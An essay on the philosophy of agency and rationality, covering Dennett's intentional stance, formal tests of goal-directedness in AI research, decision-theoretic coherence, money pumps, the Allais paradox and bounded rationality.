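If you play chess against a computer, you can often predict its next move without knowing how it works or how it learned to play. You assume that it is trying to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Daniel Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way. Dretske and Butlin would want to know how the program acquired its goal.

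Dennett called this method of prediction the *intentional stance*. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can perceive.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

If a hungry cat has a clear view of a bird, you assume that the cat believes the bird is there and wants to eat it, and you predict that it will creep closer. This method doesn't require you to find the beliefs inside the system. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" by it as an intentional system.

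We can predict behaviour in other ways. We take the *design stance* when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because that is what it is for, and the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, explain why the physical stance is better for a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's parabolic path, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path unexplained.

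### Does agency depend on the observer?

The usefulness of a method of prediction depends on who uses it. Dennett imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything people do from the particles in their bodies. These Martians wouldn't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people to predict their behaviour, but people would clearly still be agents if such observers existed.

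Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he phones in an order for shares. He could have placed the same order by email or in different words, with the same effect on the market. The Martians could calculate each case separately and never notice that in all of them he wants the shares.

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. For example, if a thousand tiles alternate between black and white with ten mistakes, it takes fewer words to state the rule and list the mistakes than to give the colour of every tile. The shorter description is available whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each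 with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which was correct.

This answers the worry that agency is only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't satisfy people who think beliefs must help produce behaviour. Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting what a system does is different from finding the mechanism that starts its actions. For example, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, even though it never works anything out.

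In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) keeps Dennett's test but treats passing it as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity consists in that explanatory success. For List, an agent really has beliefs and desires, and the evidence for them is especially strong if we can't adequately explain its behaviour without them. He argues on this basis that some AI systems may be agents.

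I think this is the better view because it can account for the conversation machine. The machine's replies are evidence that it is intelligent, but we would withdraw that conclusion if we opened it up and found the list. However, how strongly a successful prediction supports agency then depends on how well we have compared agency with simpler explanations, which may fit the behaviour equally well, as with Sterelny's drives and desires.

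### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate whether a system's observed behaviour supports describing it as a *device* or as an *agent*. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes.

Suppose an animal must turn left or right ten times, and it turns towards food every time. If it is seeking the food and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the probability of ten correct turns is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The behaviour is therefore about 357 times as probable if the animal is seeking food as it is if the animal is turning at random. An observer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 99.7% sure that the animal is seeking food.

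But a coin is a weak alternative to compare with the goal-seeker. A simple device with no goal, which follows a rule of turning towards whichever side smells more strongly of food, could also turn correctly 90% of the time. The probability of ten correct turns is again about 0.35, so the ratio is 1, and the turns give us no reason to prefer the goal-seeker to the scent-follower.

The conclusion then depends on how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices half of the initial probability each, and divide each half among particular goals or rules. If an observer considers four goals and a hundred rules, with equal weights within each group, the goal of reaching food starts with a quarter of the agents' half and the scent rule with a hundredth of the devices' half. The goal therefore comes out 25 times as probable, although the two predict the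 turns equally well. An observer who had thought of only four rules would find them equally probable. The most general version of the method gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, which is less arbitrary than counting whatever rules come to mind.

The researchers tried the method on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under a device description, the object reacted only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, while under an agent description it was heading for one of the balloons. When the object went straight to a balloon, the agent description explained its path about 940 times as well as the device description. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach. An object that went round in circles counted as a device. So did one that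 followed the walls by turning right whenever it met one, although it could seem to be trying to avoid them.

Another object set off towards one balloon and then went to a different one. A device explained its path better than an agent that had to keep the same goal throughout. Once the researchers allowed agents to change their minds occasionally, the agent description explained the path much better than the device description. People often change their minds, so a comparison that leaves this out could classify an ordinary person as a device.

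A thermostat is a borderline case of agency, because "switch on the heating when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near twenty degrees". AlphaGo's policy network, which chooses moves in the board game Go, is much easier to describe by its goal. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. This is true even when the network only reacts to the current position and doesn't search ahead.

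### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

We can tell the goal-seeker from the scent-follower by moving the food to the side with the weaker smell. Once the animal has had time to discover the change, a goal-seeker will start turning the other way, while a scent-follower will keep turning toward the stronger smell.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of test in *Discovering Agents* to define agents as systems that would change their *policy* (their way of choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. They argue that the calculation by Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it could classify a lucky accident as agency. For example, a rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They also point out that if a system makes just one choice between two options,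 its behaviour is so easy to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.3.

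If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, trying to go right gives it only a 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3 chance of getting the cheese, while trying to go left gives it a 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had enough trials to learn about the ice will start trying to go left.

A further experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters give out cheese wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Watching the mouse run to the right is less informative, because it might do so because it likes the right-hand square.

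A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will still switch the device on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. For the same reason, they usually count the training of a reinforcement learner as part of the agent, but do not count the finished system as an agent by itself if it can no longer learn.

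This conflicts with Butlin's view that a trained system can remain an agent after its learning stops. The disagreement also applies to people. Someone who can no longer form new memories may keep looking for a cup in a cupboard that the family emptied last week. The person is still looking for the cup, despite failing to adapt. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the person would adapt if told where the cup was, and so would pass a test that informed them of the change in a suitable way.

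Including the designers also makes the test rather easy to pass, since they can adapt without the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Knowing this helps us predict what a system will do, but it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the system.

Part of the disagreement may be about how quickly a system has to adapt. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and would measure how fast it happens, how well it works and how many kinds of change the system can handle.

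Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a similar requirement for a system's inner workings. They distinguish systems that only react, systems that also have a memory but process information by fixed rules, and systems whose own activity changes their rules. They argue that only the third kind can be agents, though not all are. They prefer this to a behavioural test because behaviour can mislead, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

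The adaptation test partly avoids the poker problem, since it depends on what the player would do with different cards. But it works perfectly only under strong assumptions, namely that experimenters can change how each part of the situation works and that the agents respond in the best possible way. It can also fail if two agents share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied their procedure to a person and a robot assistant in this situation, it identified them as a single agent.

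### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and measure how much a goal helps us predict behaviour. To do this, they need a model of how a system with that goal would behave if it were imperfect. For each level of success, they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. They then select the level that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision, the score is

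average of log(probability the model gave to the chosen action) − log(1 / number of options)

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability it gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing between the two directions averages ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores about 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

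These scores measure evidence in the same sense as the calculation with the ten turns. If a mouse goes towards the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the 80% model explains its choices about seven times as well as chance. If it goes towards the cheese in all ten, a model that predicts it will always do so explains them 1,024 times as well as chance.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since we can predict it just as well. This is sensible, because running away from the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than running towards it. The score must be 0 if the system can't affect the thing it supposedly wants. It also falls as the goal becomes easier to reach. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four in a simulated world with a cliff, the best strategy for reaching it scored lower, because more strategies would have succeeded anyway.

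However, the score depends only on behaviour in the situations observed, so a scent-follower that always reaches the cheese will also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that testing how a system responds to changes, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from false ones. They also warn that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong thing. For example, a mouse looking for water could get a low score for cheese.

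The choice can also make a score meaninglessly high. If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, we can say its goal is to do exactly that, and it will get the highest possible score. The researchers therefore think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test for holding people accountable for AI systems. It scores a system's behaviour for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They define intentionality as this profile of behaviour, so a system that scores high is intentional by their definition. A realist such as List would still want to know what produced the behaviour.

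### Does every measurement need a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid choices like these. They start from an account of agency much like that of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each of its four conditions depends on something the observer chooses:

- **A boundary.** If someone is feeling their way with a stick, we could include the stick in the agent or leave it out.
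- **Being the source of action.** Whether the test by Kenton and colleagues finds an agent can depend on which variables we include, as they acknowledge themselves.
- **A goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at twenty degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to twenty, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. We need some principle for excluding such goals.
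- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we require the rule itself to change.

They call these choices a *reference frame* and present their case as a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

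Whether a system is an agent could depend on the frame of reference and still be an objective matter. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are objective facts. In the same way, it could be an objective fact that a thermostat is an agent if we include its designers and isn't one if we don't. The claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is more troubling, because if it's true, we can call almost anything an agent by choosing a suitable frame.

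But some of the possible frames are better than others. MacDermott and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who waters his grass with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. That model leaves out nearly everything he can do, so it is a poor guide to whether he is an agent.

Facts about causes can rule out some frames. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, measures how much information a system's available choices carry about what happens later. In one of his simulations, a fixed schedule from outside drives the changes. If we wrongly treat the schedule as the system's own choice, the system appears to have one bit of control, equivalent to a choice between two distinguishable outcomes. If we model the schedule correctly, the system has none. His measure still requires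 a frame, because it depends on a time horizon and on which outcomes we decide to track.

### What competence reveals about the inside

All of these tests start from behaviour. We can sometimes learn a lot about a system's inner states from its behaviour, though a realist may doubt this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if a system is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, we can recover a model of its environment from its choices.

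A *world model* here is an estimate of how probable each next state is, given the current state and the action. We can recover a system's world model by giving the system goals with two alternatives. Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens with probability 0.7. We ask it either to beep and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or to flash a light and then have it open more than six times. The probability of at most six openings is about 0.35, so a perfect robot will flash. If we replace six with seven, the probability of at most seven openings is about 0.62, so the robot will beep. From the point at which it switches, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, even if nobody has told us so.

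Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate, δ. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal with up to *n* steps. If *P* is the true probability of some change and *P̂* is the estimate we recover, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability is 0.7 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.22 for goals with 11 steps and about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned more about its world, although it may still know little about very rare events.

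The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough. In the original experiments, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the required competence.

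The result doesn't apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at bringing about immediate results, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to the rat in the previous section that relied on stored values, because it had learned to pursue only one goal. Its stored values would be of little help if it had to reach the other room without pressing the lever.

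The theorem counts against Rodney Brooks's view, quoted in the paper, that the world is its own best model and intelligent behaviour needs no other. A system that can pursue many different goals over many steps must contain the information in a model of the world, even if nobody designed it to build one.

A system can contain that information without using it as a model. Tree rings contain information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't use that information as a model. The robot's choices likewise allow us to work out how often the door opens, and we could do so even if the robot had a separate stored response for every goal. To find out whether the robot has something like a belief about the door, we would have to look inside it for a state that stands for how often the door opens, and check whether changing that state changes what the robot does across many different goals.

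## How rational an agent must be

A robot may contain a state that stands for how often a door opens, but it doesn't follow that the robot believes anything about the door. Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) argues that whether someone has a particular belief depends on what else they believe and want. For example, nobody can believe that a piece of ice is melting without many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and solid and turns into water.

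Suppose a woman takes a carton of milk from the fridge and drinks from it. The natural explanation is that she wants milk and believes the carton contains some. But she might hate milk and believe the carton contains juice. Or she might want juice, know that this is milk, and regularly do the opposite of what would get her what she wants. If we allow that most of her beliefs may be false and most of her reasoning bad, all these explanations fit, along with countless others. Asking her won't help, because her words could then mean almost anything too. Davidson concludes that we have to start from the *principle of charity*, the assumption that she is mostly consistent, mostly right about her surroundings and wants much the same things as other people. If someone were completely irrational, we could not attribute any beliefs or desires to them, and there would be no agent to interpret.

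Critics such as John Campbell point out that people's beliefs sometimes have effects that make no rational sense. A man might be convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife but never look for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* answers on Davidson's behalf that we can recognise such a belief only against a background of mostly rational thought. We can say what this man believes because he still knows what wives and impostors are. So Davidson's argument rules out only someone who is irrational most of the time.

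A realist may object that this shows only what an interpreter must assume, and that a creature could have beliefs nobody can work out. Davidson's second argument doesn't depend on interpreters. Suppose a man wants to stay dry but has no tendency to pick up an umbrella or look for shelter, and draws no conclusions about what the weather will do to his washing. It is hard to see what could make any of his states the belief that it is about to rain. I find this more convincing, but it doesn't tell us how much coherence an agent needs. Davidson says this is a matter of degree and that there is no definite list of basic principles. Decision theory has a much more exact standard.

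### What the axioms say and what the theorem proves

The online forum LessWrong's *Agent* page defines a rational agent as something with a utility function and beliefs about its surroundings, which works out what each action open to it would lead to and picks whichever gives it the most utility. People often defend definitions like this by appealing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among gambles, where a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Abram Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, lists its four axioms, which in words are:

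1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Continuity.** If B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that offers some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble that offers the same chance of B.

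By the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. To find a gamble's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She would most like to stay dry without carrying the umbrella, and would least like to get wet. We can set the utilities of these outcomes at 10 and 0, since the choice of scale is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Continuity implies that some gamble between these two outcomes is as good for her as staying dry but carrying the umbrella. If that gamble is an even chance of each, carrying the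 umbrella has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Another walker might rank the three outcomes in the same order but dislike carrying an umbrella more. If carrying it is only as good for him as a gamble with one chance in three of the best outcome, it has a utility of about 3.3, and he leaves the umbrella at home.

We can't infer from the theorem how either walker makes decisions. Someone who follows the rule "take the umbrella if rain is more likely than not" will make the same choices as the first walker whatever the forecast, without calculating anything. As Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains, rational people need only act *as if* they maximise expected utility, and may never have heard of it. So we can't use the theorem to show that a system stores a utility function or evaluates consequences, which the LessWrong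 definition requires.

A utility of 5 doesn't explain why a walker takes her umbrella if we chose that number to fit her preferences. Kibble, in *Communication Breakdown*, quotes Davidson's remark that the axioms of decision theory add little to explanations of action, compared with the beliefs and desires we attribute to the agent. Kibble also reports José Luis Bermúdez's view that a theory of rationality has to guide, assess and explain action, and that decision theory can't do all three at once.

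The theorem also doesn't prove that anyone should obey the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers reject completeness as a requirement because they think rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't oblige them to make any. For example, someone may have no view on whether a monk's life is better than a happy libertine's. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without breaking the other axioms.

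### Three dollars for nothing

Davidson describes a tenant choosing among a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. She prefers the large house to the medium one because the extra space is worth the small difference in rent, and the medium to the small for the same reason. But she prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much to pay for the extra space. Each preference makes some sense, but together they violate transitivity.

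Suppose she holds the lease on the large house and would pay a dollar to act on each of her preferences. An agent offers to swap her lease for one on the small house for $1, and she accepts. She then pays him another dollar to swap the small house for the medium one, and a third dollar to swap the medium house for the large one. She now has the lease she started with and $3 less, and he can begin again. This is a *money pump*, and many decision theorists take it to show that cyclic preferences are irrational.

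If the tenant knows all three offers in advance, she can avoid the trap by reasoning backwards. She can see that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the large house and $3 poorer. She prefers to refuse the second and keep the small house, having paid only $1. So she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes another set of offers that defeats this kind of foresight. In the house example, the agent first asks the tenant for $1 to keep the large house, and will make no more offers if she pays. If she refuses, he will offer her the medium house for free, and if she refuses that, the small house for free. She knows that she would accept the last offer, because she prefers the small house to the large one. The second offer is therefore a choice between the medium house and the small one, and she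 would choose the medium. That makes the first offer a choice between the medium house and the large house minus a dollar. She pays the dollar, although she could have kept the large house for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Earlier versions, in which the exploiter keeps repeating his offers, were weaker because they assumed that the tenant would still trust herself to choose rationally after she had made an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption by using offers like the ones above, which stop as soon as she makes the choice that backward reasoning recommends.

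The tenant could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that decision. Rabinowicz accepts in *Money Pump with Foresight* that nobody can exploit such a *resolute* chooser. But when the last offer comes, she will have to turn down a house she prefers when nothing else is at stake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because what is rational now depends only on what can still happen. People who value keeping to their plans will disagree. Rabinowicz also questions whether being open to exploitation has to be a sign of irrationality.

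Even if the money pump proves that the tenant is irrational, it doesn't show that she isn't an agent. The pump works only because she pays each dollar for a reason. Davidson doubted that we could ever clearly attribute cyclic preferences to someone, but Cherniak replies in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that such preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do. Cherniak seems right, since Davidson's own account of the rents makes the tenant's preferences easy to understand. A committee's preferences can also form a cycle, even if no member's do.

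### A choice that no utilities can explain

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that pose a problem for the independence axiom. Both involve a lottery in which you will draw one of 100 tickets at random. You first choose between A and B, then separately between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
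| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A because it guarantees them a million dollars. In the second choice they will probably win nothing either way, so they choose D for the bigger prize.

No utilities fit this pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

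u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5)

If the same person prefers D to C, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1)

The two results contradict each other whatever utilities the person assigns to the prizes, even if they care much less about the fifth million than the first. The table shows why. For tickets 12 to 100, A and B give the same prize as each other, and so do C and D. If we cover up that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

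When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller prizes in 1979, 61% of the people they asked chose the pattern that no utilities fit. Some decision theorists think these people are making a mistake, while others think the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts aversion to risk among four major challenges to expected utility, along with infinite value, incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities. Whichever side is right, perfect coherence can't be a condition of agency. If agents had to satisfy the axioms, most of the people in that experiment would not be agents, yet they understood the prizes, weighed the odds and chose for reasons they could state.

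### Why coherence can also be too easy

A defender of the axioms can say that the table leaves out regret. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, which feels much worse than just getting nothing. Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million ordinarily have utilities of 0, 10 and 12, but that getting nothing with this regret has a utility of −20. Then A has an expected utility of 10, and B has one of 0.01 × (−20) + 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 = 9.9. C has an expected utility of 1.1, and D has one of 1.2. A person with these utilities would choose A and D, as many people do.

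This may be a fair description of some people. But the same method can make anyone's behaviour count as coherent. The tenant is coherent if we say that she prefers having the large house after three swaps to having it without any. So is a man who spends an hour pushing a door marked "pull". If we give a utility of 1 to the exact series of pushes he makes and 0 to everything else he might have done, he has maximised his utility. MacDermott and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to measure goals. If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, all behaviour is coherent, even a stone's. A high coherence score, for a language model or anything else, therefore means little until we know which outcomes the researchers treated as different.

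Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. The tenant then can't avoid violating the axioms by counting the house after three swaps as a different outcome from the same house with no swaps, unless it is reasonable to care about the swaps themselves. This lets the axioms rule out some preferences, but they no longer test for coherence alone, because we first have to judge what it is reasonable to care about.

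That judgement is even harder for a creature very different from us. We would do better to find out which differences affect its behaviour across many situations, much as Kenton and colleagues changed the ice to find out what their mouse wanted. We might then find that the man at the door wants to get through it and is doing badly at that.

### Some of the useful inferences

If perfect coherence is too strict a requirement for agents, and consistency with some utility function rules out no behaviour, the right requirement must lie in between. Cherniak holds that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

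Cherniak starts from how well we predict one another. In his example, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "Fire!". She runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes could not have predicted this if her beliefs and desires had no effect on what she did. But he didn't need to assume that she was perfectly rational, and a theory that applied only to perfectly rational people would have been useless for predicting what she did, since no human being is perfectly rational.

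The same argument applies to reasoning. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. She also knows that her house is below the dam, and she doesn't want to drown. If she never concluded that the dam will break, or drew any other useful conclusion from these supposed beliefs, they could not guide what she does, and we would have no good reason to say she had them. So an agent must make *some* of the useful inferences open to it. Valid inferences are not enough if none of them helps her decide what to do, as when she only ever infers "it's raining and it's raining" from "it's raining".

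An agent can't make *all* the useful inferences, however. Generations of mathematicians accepted the axioms of number theory and wanted to know whether they implied Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody thought that failing to work this out meant that they didn't believe the axioms. Cherniak points out that a creature able to make every useful inference would find most of mathematics trivial. Even a computer the size of the galaxy, running until the end of the universe, couldn't make them all.

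Similarly, an agent must remove some of the inconsistencies among its beliefs, but not all. Some are too hard to notice, and others last because people use different beliefs in different situations and never put them together. Davidson thinks that a man can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, provided he keeps the two beliefs apart, but that nobody can believe the plain contradiction "I am bald and not bald".

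Cherniak adds that an agent must not do too many things that make no sense given its beliefs and desires. Otherwise, something that moved at random would count as an agent, since it would eventually do a few sensible things by luck.

Dennett had asked how anyone could choose a standard of rationality below perfection without being arbitrary. Cherniak replies that the right standard depends on the creature's psychology. It would be very odd for a trumpeter who is thinking both "if I play, the landlord will be angry" and "I am playing" not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. If he hasn't thought about the landlord all week, the same failure is an ordinary lapse. Other creatures may find different inferences easy, so we should not expect them to make the ones we make.

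Cherniak's answer is good, but it leaves the boundary vague and risks excusing too much. We could say that a thermostat makes the one inference its psychology allows. Cherniak can reply that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a thermostat can meet them and still lack beliefs. His view can therefore help us show that a system is not an agent, but to show that it is one we also need something else, such as the accounts of representation and learning.

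Hooker's *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994), which examines Cherniak's arguments, distinguishes simplifications that we can gradually correct from idealisations that remove something essential. A physicist's frictionless surface is an example of the first kind. Cherniak puts perfect rationality closer to the second. He compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, because people don't come close to perfect rationality when a decision requires difficult reasoning.

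### Good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that an account of rational choice should reflect limits of time, information and computing power, an approach he called *bounded rationality*. A courier with 15 parcels, for example, can deliver them in more than 1.3 trillion different orders. A computer that checked a million orders a second would need about 15 days to compare them all. Better search methods can shorten this, but the courier still does well to settle for a reasonably short route and set off. Simon called this *satisficing*, which means looking for a good enough option and taking it.

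The courier isn't maximising even if she takes into account the time she spends thinking, because working out exactly how long to think is another difficult problem. To find the best answer to that, she would first have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end. At some point she has to rely on a habit or a rule of thumb. Machines have the same limits. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, which is about advanced AI, notes that an agent with limited computing power can't evaluate every possible action, so it can't literally maximise expected utility except in very simple cases.

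Cherniak also argues that a person needs to do less to have beliefs than they ought to do with them. Someone who wants to be fully rational, within human limits, should make every inference that is both feasible and useful at the time. If the courier forgets that the bridge is closed and drives to it, she has failed by this standard, but she did believe that the bridge was closed.

### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

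Peter Wason's selection task, from the 1960s, provides some of the best-known evidence of poor human reasoning. Participants see four cards, showing A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, whatever is on its other side.

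In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show that people are irrational. He thought we can discover the rules of good reasoning only by drawing on the considered intuitions of ordinary people. These intuitions also show what people can do when nothing interferes. He concluded that the rules will always match people's underlying *competence*, and that any mistakes must be errors of *performance*, like a fluent speaker's slips of the tongue. People do much better on versions of the task about familiar matters, such as checking whether anyone in a bar is drinking beer under age, which supports his view.

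Stephen Stich disagreed. Some people believe that a coin that has landed heads five times in a row is more likely to land tails next, and they may still believe it after careful thought. Cohen's account makes it hard to explain why they are wrong, but they are, as they will discover if they bet on it. Stich concluded that people's underlying competence could itself be faulty, and that it is up to psychologists to find out whether it is.

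Stich has the stronger argument here. If what people accept on reflection can be wrong, we can't know in advance that all their mistakes are slips. But his conclusion threatens Davidson less than it may seem. The people who turn over the 4 have understood the instructions, can read the cards and choose that card because they think it is relevant. We couldn't describe their mistake if they hadn't got all this right. So experiments can show that people reason badly in particular ways, even systematically, but not that they are irrational in everything they do.

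### Making sense to oneself and being right

Davidson once came back from work on a warm afternoon and walked into the house next door by mistake. He sat down and was slightly surprised when his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, but he assumed that she was visiting and being kind. Then he noticed that the furniture had moved, and supposed that his wife had rearranged it, as she often did. Some of it was new, so he concluded that she had bought it. He realised where he was only when he saw that the whole room was a mirror image of his own.

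Until then, his beliefs fitted together fairly well because he kept inventing explanations to make them fit, but he failed to give the evidence its proper weight. *Coherence* is a relation among a person's own attitudes, whereas *responding correctly to reasons* also depends on the evidence they have and on what is worth doing. A person can also respond correctly to reasons without being fully coherent. An author may believe each of the thousand statements in her book, and also believe that a book this long contains an error, with excellent evidence for every one of these beliefs. They can't all be true, but it would be unreasonable of her to give up any of them.

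Davidson tried to explain his mistake as a kind of incoherence. Like everyone else, he thought that a person who keeps having to invent strange explanations should consider other hypotheses, but he had not done so. This explanation fits Davidson, who had good standards and failed to apply them. It is less clear how it applies to someone who faithfully followed worse standards. Davidson answers that nobody can lack the basic standards altogether and still have thoughts. But a person could have them and still be far too ready to believe in conspiracies, without contradicting any principle they hold.

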